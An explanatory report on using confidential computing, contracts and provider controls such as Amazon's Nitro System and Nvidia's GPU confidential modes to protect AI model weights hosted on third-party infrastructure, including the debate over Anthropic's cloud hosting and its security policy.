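# Confidential computing for protecting AI model weights on third-party infrastructure

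## Model weights on machines that someone else owns

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The developer starts with a fixed structure, called the architecture, and adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model gives useful output. The file of finished weights is most of what the developer has to sell. Many developers run this file on computers owned by someone else, such as a cloud company, a customer or a data-centre operator abroad, and need some assurance that the owner will not copy it. That assurance usually comes from a contract, backed by audits and the provider's reputation. Confidential computing instead relies on hardware that holds the weights in memory that the machine's own administrators should be unable to read. The model owner hands over the decryption key only after the hardware has produced a signed statement identifying the software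 it is running.

### Why a copy is enough

Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The thief can run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by early 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports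 about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a small number of secured servers, whereas a developer's know-how is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). This helps the defender, because technical controls can be applied to a definite target.

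A model with one trillion parameters (here, individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. Published models show that this is a realistic size. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) lists GLM-5.3 with 753 billion parameters and a size of about 756 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only about 1,560 gigabytes, because its developer stores most of them at lower precision. Lower precision can also shrink an existing model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a minimum serving memory of 646 gigabytes at eight bits per weight and 370 gigabytes with a four-bit format, with a small loss of accuracy. A thief may therefore be content with a smaller file than the one the developer runs. Even at full size, a 1-terabyte file fits on a single ordinary drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second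 network connection can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes.

The whole file also sits in one place while the model is running. Large models run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do most of the computation, and AMD (2026) described loading Kimi K3 onto a single platform with eight of them. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for any one token, but different tokens use different experts, so all 896 must stay in accelerator memory. If the 1-terabyte model were spread evenly over a similar machine, each chip would hold 125 gigabytes. Anyone who can read that machine's memory can read the complete model. Busy services need more than one machine. The Kimi K3 deployment guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends several for production traffic.

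### Three parties, three settings

Three parties are involved when a model answers a request. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes what each party wants.

The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the data owner and the infrastructure provider. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model, though a bank that adapts a public model with its own records becomes a model owner too. The data owner is the customer or user who sends a prompt and gets an answer, and wants both hidden from the infrastructure provider and often from the model owner. The infrastructure provider owns or operates the machines. The secrets it wants protected are mostly other people's, and it wants them hidden even from itself so that it can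 assure customers that it has no access. Some providers only rent out machines, on which the model owner builds its own service. Others run the model themselves and sell access to it, which brings more of the provider's software near the weights.

"The provider" also covers more than one kind of adversary. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a rogue administrator or intruder, who steals or tampers against the provider's wishes, from a provider that breaks its agreements as a matter of policy, for example by quietly swapping in a cheaper, less precise version of a model. The paper argues that a cloud company's promises are often not enough for banks, insurers and hospitals, and presents a system in which the model owner trusts only the hardware. Several of the researchers work for Intel, which sells such hardware, so their view of what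 is sufficient deserves some caution. The distinction is still sound, because a contract binds the company but does much less to stop an intruder the company hasn't noticed.

How much any of this matters depends on where the machine stands.

In a large cloud, the model owner rents machines from a provider that has many customers and a lot to lose from a scandal. The provider's staff, not the model owner's, handle the hardware, and the provider's software runs underneath everything the model owner installs.

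At a customer's own site, the infrastructure provider and the data owner are the same organisation. A hospital or a ministry may insist that its records never leave the building, so the model has to run there. The customer keeps control of its data, but the 1-terabyte file of weights is in a room to which the model owner has no key. The people who have the key are among those the owner wants to prevent from obtaining the weights.

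A developer may choose a data centre in another country because it is close to users or has spare power. The operator there is subject to a different government, which may be able to order it to cooperate or seize the machines. The operator may therefore be unable to honour its contract even if it intends to.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, describes encryption of data at rest and in transit as common, and protection of data in use as the remaining challenge.

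The model owner encrypts the 1-terabyte file before uploading it, so someone who intercepts the transfer or pulls the disk out of the server gets meaningless bytes. To run the model, however, the server must decrypt the weights. Running a trained model, called inference, consists mostly of multiplying weights by numbers derived from the prompt and adding up the results. Suppose one weight is 3 and the input is 2, so the chip needs to compute 6. If ordinary encryption has turned the 3 into 201, the chip can compute 402, but no key will turn 402 back into 6, because ordinary ciphers are designed to destroy the arithmetic relations between numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also conclude that inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

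Encryption no longer protects the weights once a conventional server has decrypted them into memory. The operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs. On a rented machine, a hypervisor usually runs beneath the operating system. It divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and can read the memory of all of them. An administrator who controls either layer can copy the decrypted weights, or copy the key as it arrives. The weights stay in memory for as long as the service is up, whereas a prompt passes through the machine in seconds or minutes.

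### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects data in use by computing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, a TEE gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Outsiders include the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. For model weights, preventing changes to the code matters as much as keeping the data secret, because a small change to a program with legitimate access to the weights is enough to make it send them out.

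The isolation has to come from hardware because software protection can be overridden by the layer beneath it. A program can hide its memory from other programs, but the operating system can override that protection, and the hypervisor can override the operating system. If the chip enforces the isolation, the provider's administrators have no lower software layer from which to bypass it.

A barrier is of little use to a remote model owner unless they can check that it exists, which attestation lets them do. The hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) that changes if the software it covers changes. It then signs a statement containing the measurement and the hardware's identity. The model owner compares the measurement with the one expected for software they have approved. If the two match, the owner can release the key to the weights. If they don't, the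 owner withholds the key, and the machine holds 1 terabyte of encrypted data that it cannot decrypt.

The signature can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret. That key and the component that guards it are the root of trust. Every later check depends on them, because someone who extracts the key could forge statements for a machine that protects nothing. The trusted computing base is the wider set of hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the provider's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from that set. The model owner must still trust the chip maker and whoever wrote and reviewed the program inside the TEE, so the people they rely on are different and possibly fewer.

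The Consortium's stated goal is only to make access by a platform's owner or operator economically or logically unviable as an attack. It concedes that nation states and others may weigh the costs differently. That reservation may be minor for a payroll database, but it matters more for model weights that cost a hundred million dollars to produce, because an attacker can spend quite a lot to steal them and still profit.

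### Computing on encrypted numbers

In principle, homomorphic encryption could let a server run a model without decrypting the data it computes on. It uses ciphers that preserve arithmetic, so multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted product. The model owner would then not have to trust a chip maker's hardware isolation.

Homomorphic encryption slows computation. Each encrypted number becomes part of a large polynomial, and successive multiplications reduce how much more computation the server can do before it must run a slow refresh called bootstrapping. Steps that are not additions or multiplications, such as the exponentials and divisions inside a language model, must be replaced with polynomial approximations.

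Inference under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) became faster in 2026. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a 128-token prompt through an eight-billion-parameter model in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover reading a prompt of perhaps a hundred words, before the model has produced a full answer. Judging by its memory and arithmetic speed, one H100 should need roughly a hundredth of a second without encryption. The slowdown is still close to the factor of up to 10,000 that Chrapek and colleagues cited in 2024, and the 1-terabyte model has 125 times as many parameters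 as Llama 3 8B.

A more basic problem for model owners is that these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Fan and colleagues state outright that they do not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypting the weights as an alternative to encrypting prompts, with the choice depending on whether the model owner is willing to share the model with the server. Hiding both requires multiplying encrypted weights by encrypted inputs, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an especially large amount of computation. Homomorphic encryption alone also gives no assurance that the server ran the right program. It may one day work for small models whose users can tolerate slow responses, but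 it is not a practical substitute for a TEE at the scale of a trillion parameters.

### Protecting weights and protecting user data

Much of what companies sell as confidential AI protects prompts and answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights as an independent goal, so a system may do either or both. If the provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to a TEE that holds the weights, the weights are protected from the provider but the prompts are not. If a hospital sends encrypted prompts to a TEE running a model that anyone can download, the patients' records are protected, and there are no secret weights to steal.

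*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) sketches a design in which user text must be readable on two servers, the one that handles the request and the one that runs the model, and the answer must get back to the user. Model weights must be readable only on the second server and never need to leave it. This makes weights easier to protect in one respect, because a large outward flow of data from a machine that should emit only text is a reason for alarm. The model owner wants to be sure that the program inside the TEE does not write out the weights, while the data owner wants to be sure that it does not log prompts. Unless the data owner can inspect the code, they have to trust the model owner on this.

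A provider that hosts someone else's model weights promises that its staff will not read the memory, that it will run only the agreed software, that it will keep unauthorised people out of the building, and that it will tell the model owner if something goes wrong. Hardware is more relevant to some of these promises than to others. In June 2025 Anthropic, which described its work as early research, said it would continue to rely on its compute providers for security in the physical data centre and in the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has concluded that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. The questions for this section are which of the provider's promises hardware enforcement can replace, and whether the answer changes when the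 machine moves from a large cloud to a customer's basement or across a border.

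## What contracts, audits and provider controls protect

A model owner who rents machines usually starts from the provider's standard contract. In the June 2026 version of its customer agreement, Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to run the service or obey the law. It also promises not to give content to a government or anyone else unless legally required, and to tell the customer about any such requirement unless the law forbids it. In separate service terms, AWS says it will not use customers' content to compete with their products, which is important to AI developers because Amazon also builds models.

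### Security duties and liability

AWS promises much less about securing customer content than about how it will use that content. The customer agreement requires AWS to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but customers remain responsible for protecting it, for example with encryption. AWS gives no warranty that content will be secure. It accepts no liability for the value of the content or for lost profits, and it caps any other damages at the fees the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

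Suppose a developer spent $100 million training a model and pays $20 million a year to host it. If Amazon carelessly let someone copy the weights, the developer could recover at most $20 million, none of it for the value of the weights or lost sales. These limits do not apply where the law forbids them, and many courts refuse to enforce such caps against deliberate wrongdoing. The cap therefore matters most for negligence, which is probably a more likely cause of a leak at a large provider than deliberate wrongdoing.

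Large developers negotiate their own terms, which they rarely publish. They can ask for a higher liability cap, a list of the staff who may touch the machines, and a deadline for reporting breaches. Providers often put breach notice in an addendum on personal data, and weights are not obviously personal data, so the owner needs a clause that explicitly covers weights. Even a good clause is useless if the provider has not noticed the theft or is responsible for it.

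Audit rights have a similar weakness. Cloud providers seldom let customers inspect a data centre. Instead, they hire an outside auditor to check a sample of records and report to customers on whether the provider's controls worked over some past period. The report is decent evidence about routine practice, but an auditor working from samples will probably miss a single copy of the weights, especially if the people who ordered the copy also supply the records.

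Amazon writes stricter terms for Outposts, servers that it owns but installs at the customer's site. AWS staff may enter to inspect the machines, and the customer must ensure that nobody else opens, moves or modifies them except in an emergency. A model owner placing weights in a hospital's server room could ask for similar terms. Amazon also tells Outposts customers that the machines may contain tamper monitoring, which suggests that it does not rely on the contract alone.

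### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law gives the owner remedies beyond the contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue someone who takes it by improper means, or who uses or discloses it knowing that someone else did. A court can order the defendant to stop, and it can award the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that sum. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order officers to seize property before the defendant hears of the lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

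US trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and European Union law has a similar condition. An owner who uploads unencrypted weights without confidentiality terms therefore gives a defendant grounds to argue that the weights were not a trade secret. The measures need only be reasonable, not the best available, so a court today would probably not fault an owner for hosting weights without a TEE. That could change if TEEs become normal practice for valuable models.

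None of these remedies can undo the theft. A court can order a thief to delete the weights, but it cannot search every drive that might hold a copy of a 1-terabyte file. If the thief publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, and the owner has only a claim against someone who may have no money or live abroad. Damages are a fair substitute for lost sales, but they do much less if strangers cause harm by running a dangerous model without its safeguards, because the people hurt may have no connection to the contract.

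### Amazon's Nitro System

A provider can also build its machines so that staff have no way to do what the contract forbids. Amazon says it has done this with the Nitro System, which underlies the virtual machines it has launched since early 2018. Amazon-designed cards handle storage, networking and management separately from the server's main processor and memory. A security chip protects the firmware, and Amazon has kept the hypervisor small.

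Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that staff can send a Nitro server only a limited set of requests, through administrative interfaces (APIs) that check authorisation and log each request. None of these requests returns customer data, and there is no all-powerful "root" account. AWS says there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of the virtual machines on it.

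In 2023, Amazon added a clause to its contract stating that its personnel have "no technical means or APIs" for reading or copying content on its Nitro machines (AWS, 2023). This goes further than a promise not to look, because it is a factual claim that someone could prove false, though few customers are in a position to try. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders find limits on operator access difficult to verify, and for Nitro they point to a third-party review.

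### What NCC Group examined

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to carry out that review in late 2022. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) assess seven claims. According to four of them, Amazon's employees cannot log in to a host, reach customer content through the administrative APIs, read encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic. According to the other three, the APIs always require authorisation, the system always logs their use, and hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

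NCC Group concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven. The consultants described access tokens that expire quickly, limits on how many machines an operator can affect, and a rule against emergency procedures that bypass security. They also judged that a malicious developer or operator could not secretly add unauthorised functions to the system.

Redford and Kuan reviewed only the design, relying on interviews with Amazon's engineers, internal documents and shared screens. They ran no hands-on tests, and they say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the finished system matches the design. Their review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and the physical environment and its security controls. They gave no assurance about later changes, including policy changes that Amazon might choose or be forced to make.

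The review is therefore good evidence that a technician with normal permissions has no command for copying a customer's weights. It is weak evidence about programming errors and no evidence about someone who physically opens the server. For physical access, customers have Amazon's own statement, in AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, that it strictly controls entry to its data centres. The consultants also counted incentives in Amazon's favour, because employee access to customer data would conflict with the company's business aims. This is a sensible argument about rogue employees, but applied to Amazon itself it assumes that the company does not want the data.

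Three years later, Amazon was still citing the same review, the only independent one listed in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) beside Amazon's own white papers and service terms. The main technical addition is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. Mulligan (2025) announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine* for servers that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor. According to Wilson, Amazon has 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the engine, including a proof that no unauthorised information flows between those virtual machines.

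A proof about the code is stronger evidence than an interview about the design. But Amazon produced the proof itself, and AWS has so far said only that it plans outside inspection of the code and proofs. A proof about software also doesn't prevent someone from attaching a probe to the memory bus.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosting

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time applied a security standard called ASL-3 to models above a certain capability level. Under that standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The promise excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level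 resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

Habryka read Anthropic's promise as covering espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in many of their cloud regions, so he inferred that its weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its team to take the weights, the team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the service to a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably had no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own to detect this. A competent team with unlimited access to the hardware could then extract the weights. He read the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as an implicit admission that ordinary data centres lacked the necessary defences, and concluded that Anthropic could not be keeping its promise. He did not think the hosting was especially reckless, and said his concern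 was whether the policy meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this held even against a provider whose top executives supported the theft, and said that Anthropic was complying if it did. By Habryka's account, Clinton then pointed to a policy update of 14 May that had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve such a theft.

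The dispute then depended on who counts as an insider. Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider as one with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or the ability to request temporary access, but had not said whether that person must work for Anthropic. Habryka thought it obvious that insiders were Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Otherwise, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and still comply. Karnofsky favoured a wider reading and cited guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. People with authorised access seemed to him a natural category, because they are hard to defend against and companies have their own reasons to vet them and limit their numbers. Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky did not believe that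 thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

Karnofsky's answer did not match the policy's wording. He had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, but the policy referred to access to the systems, and he could not explain the wording even after asking colleagues. A data-centre manager may have access to the machines without being authorised to access the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, that manager is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise still covers a theft the manager takes part in. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of this. He added that at Claude's current level of capability he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and that he would press for clearer wording in the next version.

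Habryka has the better case on the wording, because few readers would expect a promise about corporate espionage to leave out the three large companies that physically hold the weights. He guessed that there was about a 75% chance a neutral third party would agree with him. But Anthropic did not publish enough about its arrangements for outsiders to tell whether the weights were actually exposed.

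Another commenter argued that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to its data. The commenter cited Nitro's lack of any administrative bypass and NCC Group's findings, and offered Amazon as an example of what any competent cloud provider does. Habryka accepted that nobody could simply walk up and take the weights, but replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The commenter's argument is persuasive about executives and technicians who try to log in. It does not answer Habryka's scenario of specialists working on the machine with management's help, because NCC Group excluded physical security from its review. NCC Group also did not examine anything at Google or Microsoft.

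### What a provider would lose

Habryka himself thought theft by a provider unlikely. Without data, he guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with him on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. He said discovery would send executives to prison and permanently damage the company.

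Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected gain is 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value. To offset that gain, discovery would have to cost Microsoft 3% ÷ 10%, or 30% of its value. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a loss of 6% would be enough. If it were 3%, Microsoft would have to lose everything. Hodak objected that executives do not treat a felony as a business calculation. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which he thought the company had much less to gain.

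Even if Habryka's numbers are right, deterrence depends heavily on detection. Copying is hard to detect because the original file stays in place and the service keeps running, and the provider keeps the records of who entered the building and opened the machine. The model owner might learn of the theft from an employee who talks or from a rival product that behaves suspiciously like its own. An employee is more likely to talk as more people take part. If a company used the weights only for internal research, outsiders would have no product to compare.

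The threat of punishment also deters some thieves more than others. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and earn money from hosting it, so either would damage its own investment by stealing the weights. A technician who takes a bribe risks dismissal and prison but has no reason to protect the company's investment, and controls like Nitro's are most useful against that person. A small data-centre operator may be unable to pay a judgment, and a foreign one may be acting on its government's orders.

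## Isolating weights in processor and accelerator memory

How well hardware can protect a model from an operator acting on its government's orders depends on where the weights become readable between the disk and the chips that compute with them.

### From storage to computation

Suppose the 1-terabyte model runs on a server with eight Nvidia accelerators. The host copies the encrypted file into a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine that the server's main processor runs as a TEE. In the design described in Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI*, the decryption key enters this virtual machine only after attestation, and software inside it decrypts the model.

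The accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory. Software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again, using a session key it shares with the accelerator, and puts them in an area of unprotected memory called a bounce buffer. Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer, but it contains only encrypted data. The accelerator fetches the data, decrypts it and stores the weights in its own memory.

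The weights stay readable in accelerator memory while the service runs, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100.

The eight accelerators also send each other intermediate results for every token. Someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle calculate the layer's weights, so the links between accelerators need protection too.

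| Location | State of the weights | What can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, network and host memory | Encrypted with the model owner's key | Nothing without that key |
| Confidential virtual machine | Encrypted in the memory chips, readable inside the processor | Software in the virtual machine |
| Bounce buffer and connection to the accelerator | Encrypted with a session key | The virtual machine and the accelerator |
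| Accelerator memory and cores | Readable, behind access controls | Programs that the virtual machine starts on the accelerator |

### Isolation in the main processor

The two main technologies for confidential virtual machines on servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

Both give each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. According to Gu and colleagues, an engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that communicates with the memory chips, encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it as it returns. The hypervisor never receives the key. An administrator who dumps the server's memory, or a technician who removes a memory module, gets only encrypted weights.

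Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor normally maps each address the virtual machine uses to a page of physical memory, usually 4 kilobytes. If the virtual machine keeps a list of approved network destinations on one page and an outdated version remains on another, a hostile hypervisor could remap the list's address to the outdated page. The processor would decrypt that page correctly, and the virtual machine would use the outdated list without detecting the change.

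SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it should appear. The virtual machine must accept a page before using it. If the hypervisor later writes to the page or makes it appear at a different address, the processor detects the conflict and raises an error. Nvidia's confidential mode can run with an older version of AMD's technology that lacks these checks, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP to protect memory integrity.

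With TDX, a small program signed by Intel manages the protected pages. It runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter, so the hypervisor has to call it to add or remove a page. Before the hypervisor regains control, the program also saves and clears the processor's registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on.

The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time and can shut down the virtual machine at any point, so neither technology guarantees availability. A model owner worried about theft can tolerate this, since stopping the machine does not reveal the weights. A more serious limitation is that the owner must trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

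Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the hardware also detects replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory. It detects a hypervisor that attempts replay by rearranging pages, but not someone who feeds old encrypted data back through the memory bus. Some physical attacks on these processors exploit this failure to detect replay through the bus.

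### Isolation in the accelerator

Nvidia publishes few details of its confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design from patents, the company's open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components. When the H100 starts, a security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. The driver in the confidential virtual machine then negotiates a secret with the GPU, and both sides use it to derive session keys for the commands and data they exchange. The GPU also sets aside a protected region of its memory, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from reading it.

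The GPU does not encrypt that region. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but Gu and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe access control without encryption. A firewall can stop an administrator working through software, but not someone who can attach a probe behind it. Nvidia relies on the packaging to prevent probing. The memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU, while ordinary server memory is on removable modules. Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package would be difficult and probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

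Debugging tools could offer a way around the firewall because they are designed to show what a chip is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give memory dumps and performance counters as examples. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables program profiling on the GPU and restricts precise timers, because the time an operation takes might reveal secrets.

The encrypted bounce buffer is slow, and chip makers plan to replace it. A newer standard called TDISP lets the processor admit the GPU to the virtual machine's TEE, so the GPU can read protected memory directly over an encrypted connection. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid write that this hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested in 2026.

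### Why the accelerator depends on the processor

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and executives, many from AI developers and data-centre companies, is preparing defences against the most capable states. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) states that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the main processor. It calls for the accelerator to control both functions itself.

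In the earlier H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the confidential virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU receives them, holds the session keys and chooses which programs the GPU runs. An attacker who breaks the processor's TEE can therefore read the weights as they load. An attacker who breaks it after the weights have loaded can start a program that copies them out of GPU memory. The GPU's firewall does not stop this, because the command comes from the trusted virtual machine. Gu and colleagues cite a long list of published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, so such an attack is a realistic concern.

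Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline a design that removes this dependence by having the model owner release the key directly to the accelerator. The main processor only passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. One example is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base and lets the accelerator control access to its own memory. Their draft standard requires an accelerator to block the host's access to a memory region before decrypting data there, and to encrypt the results before restoring access.

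An untrusted processor can still leak weights by choosing which approved operations the accelerator runs and in what order. Suppose the model owner has approved one operation that copies numbers between memory regions and another that sends finished text to the host. Both are necessary, but a hostile host could use the first to copy weights into the output region and the second to send them out. Ascend-CC's firmware attests to the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs, so a host cannot freely combine approved operations to steal the weights. A developer could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them, alone or together, can leak data. Thiergart and colleagues note that this needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the developer's software.

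Ascend-CC makes a broken Intel or AMD TEE much less damaging, but it requires the accelerator's firmware to do more, and a flaw in that firmware could expose everything. Ascend-CC is also a research design, and new security features take years to reach commercial chips. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI developers to press chip makers for such features during chip design, and list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

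### Three generations of Nvidia hardware

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* dates early access on the H100 to July 2023 and general release to April 2024. A customer could protect a single GPU, or use a mode called Protected PCIe that assigned eight GPUs and the switches connecting them to one virtual machine. Hopper does not encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. Protected PCIe relies on keeping other customers off those connections, which does little against someone with physical access to the machine. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each also have only 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 1-terabyte model.

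The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink traffic. In August 2025, however, Nvidia (2025) still listed confidential mode only for single Blackwell GPUs, and Protected PCIe on Hopper was the only option for protecting eight GPUs together. By 2026, the company said that B200 and B300 servers could protect up to eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so the 1-terabyte model fits with room for users' requests.

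Blackwell also lets several customers share a server, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, ran two confidential virtual machines at once on a B300 server, and each saw only its own two GPUs. But the host's software still sets up the routes between GPUs, and neither customer could verify that software or the routes it chose. Encryption should limit what a wrong route reveals, but a customer using several GPUs has to trust the provider more than one using a single GPU.

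Rubin is Nvidia's third and newest generation with confidential computing, and the technology site HotHardware reported in August 2026 that it had begun shipping. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can protect 72 GPUs and 36 processors as one secure unit. The processors are Nvidia's own, so a model owner no longer needs an Intel or AMD chip in the protected system. Nvidia also offers "confidential bare metal", in which the model owner runs a dedicated machine without the provider's hypervisor, keeping the provider outside the trusted boundary. These descriptions come from Nvidia, and the independent tests discussed below cover Hopper and Blackwell, so they give no evidence about Rubin's isolation or speed.

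### Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD

A developer that uses several kinds of chip cannot rely on Nvidia's protections everywhere. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as on Nvidia GPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by the blogger elsiejang1 from about the start of 2026, found that only Nvidia appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself. The survey relies on public documents, so it may miss unannounced features, and newer chips from other companies may now offer it too.

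Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust and checks its software at startup, but a Google representative told elsiejang1 at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia benefit from the Nitro System's limits on staff access, and Amazon can check that approved software is running before it decrypts the weights. According to elsiejang1, neither chip has documented memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's confidential mode. But Nvidia's GPUs do not encrypt their memory either, and protect it with a firewall instead.

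AMD's Instinct GPUs can join an SEV-SNP virtual machine through SEV-TIO, AMD's version of the TDISP approach. The GPU has no TEE of its own, so the processor's TEE has to cover it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "bridging" and warn that it is not completely secure, partly because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. SEV-TIO encrypts this connection, so that objection does not apply to it. A bridged accelerator still needs isolation and disabled debugging on the chip, because a secure connection does not stop another program from reading the accelerator's memory.

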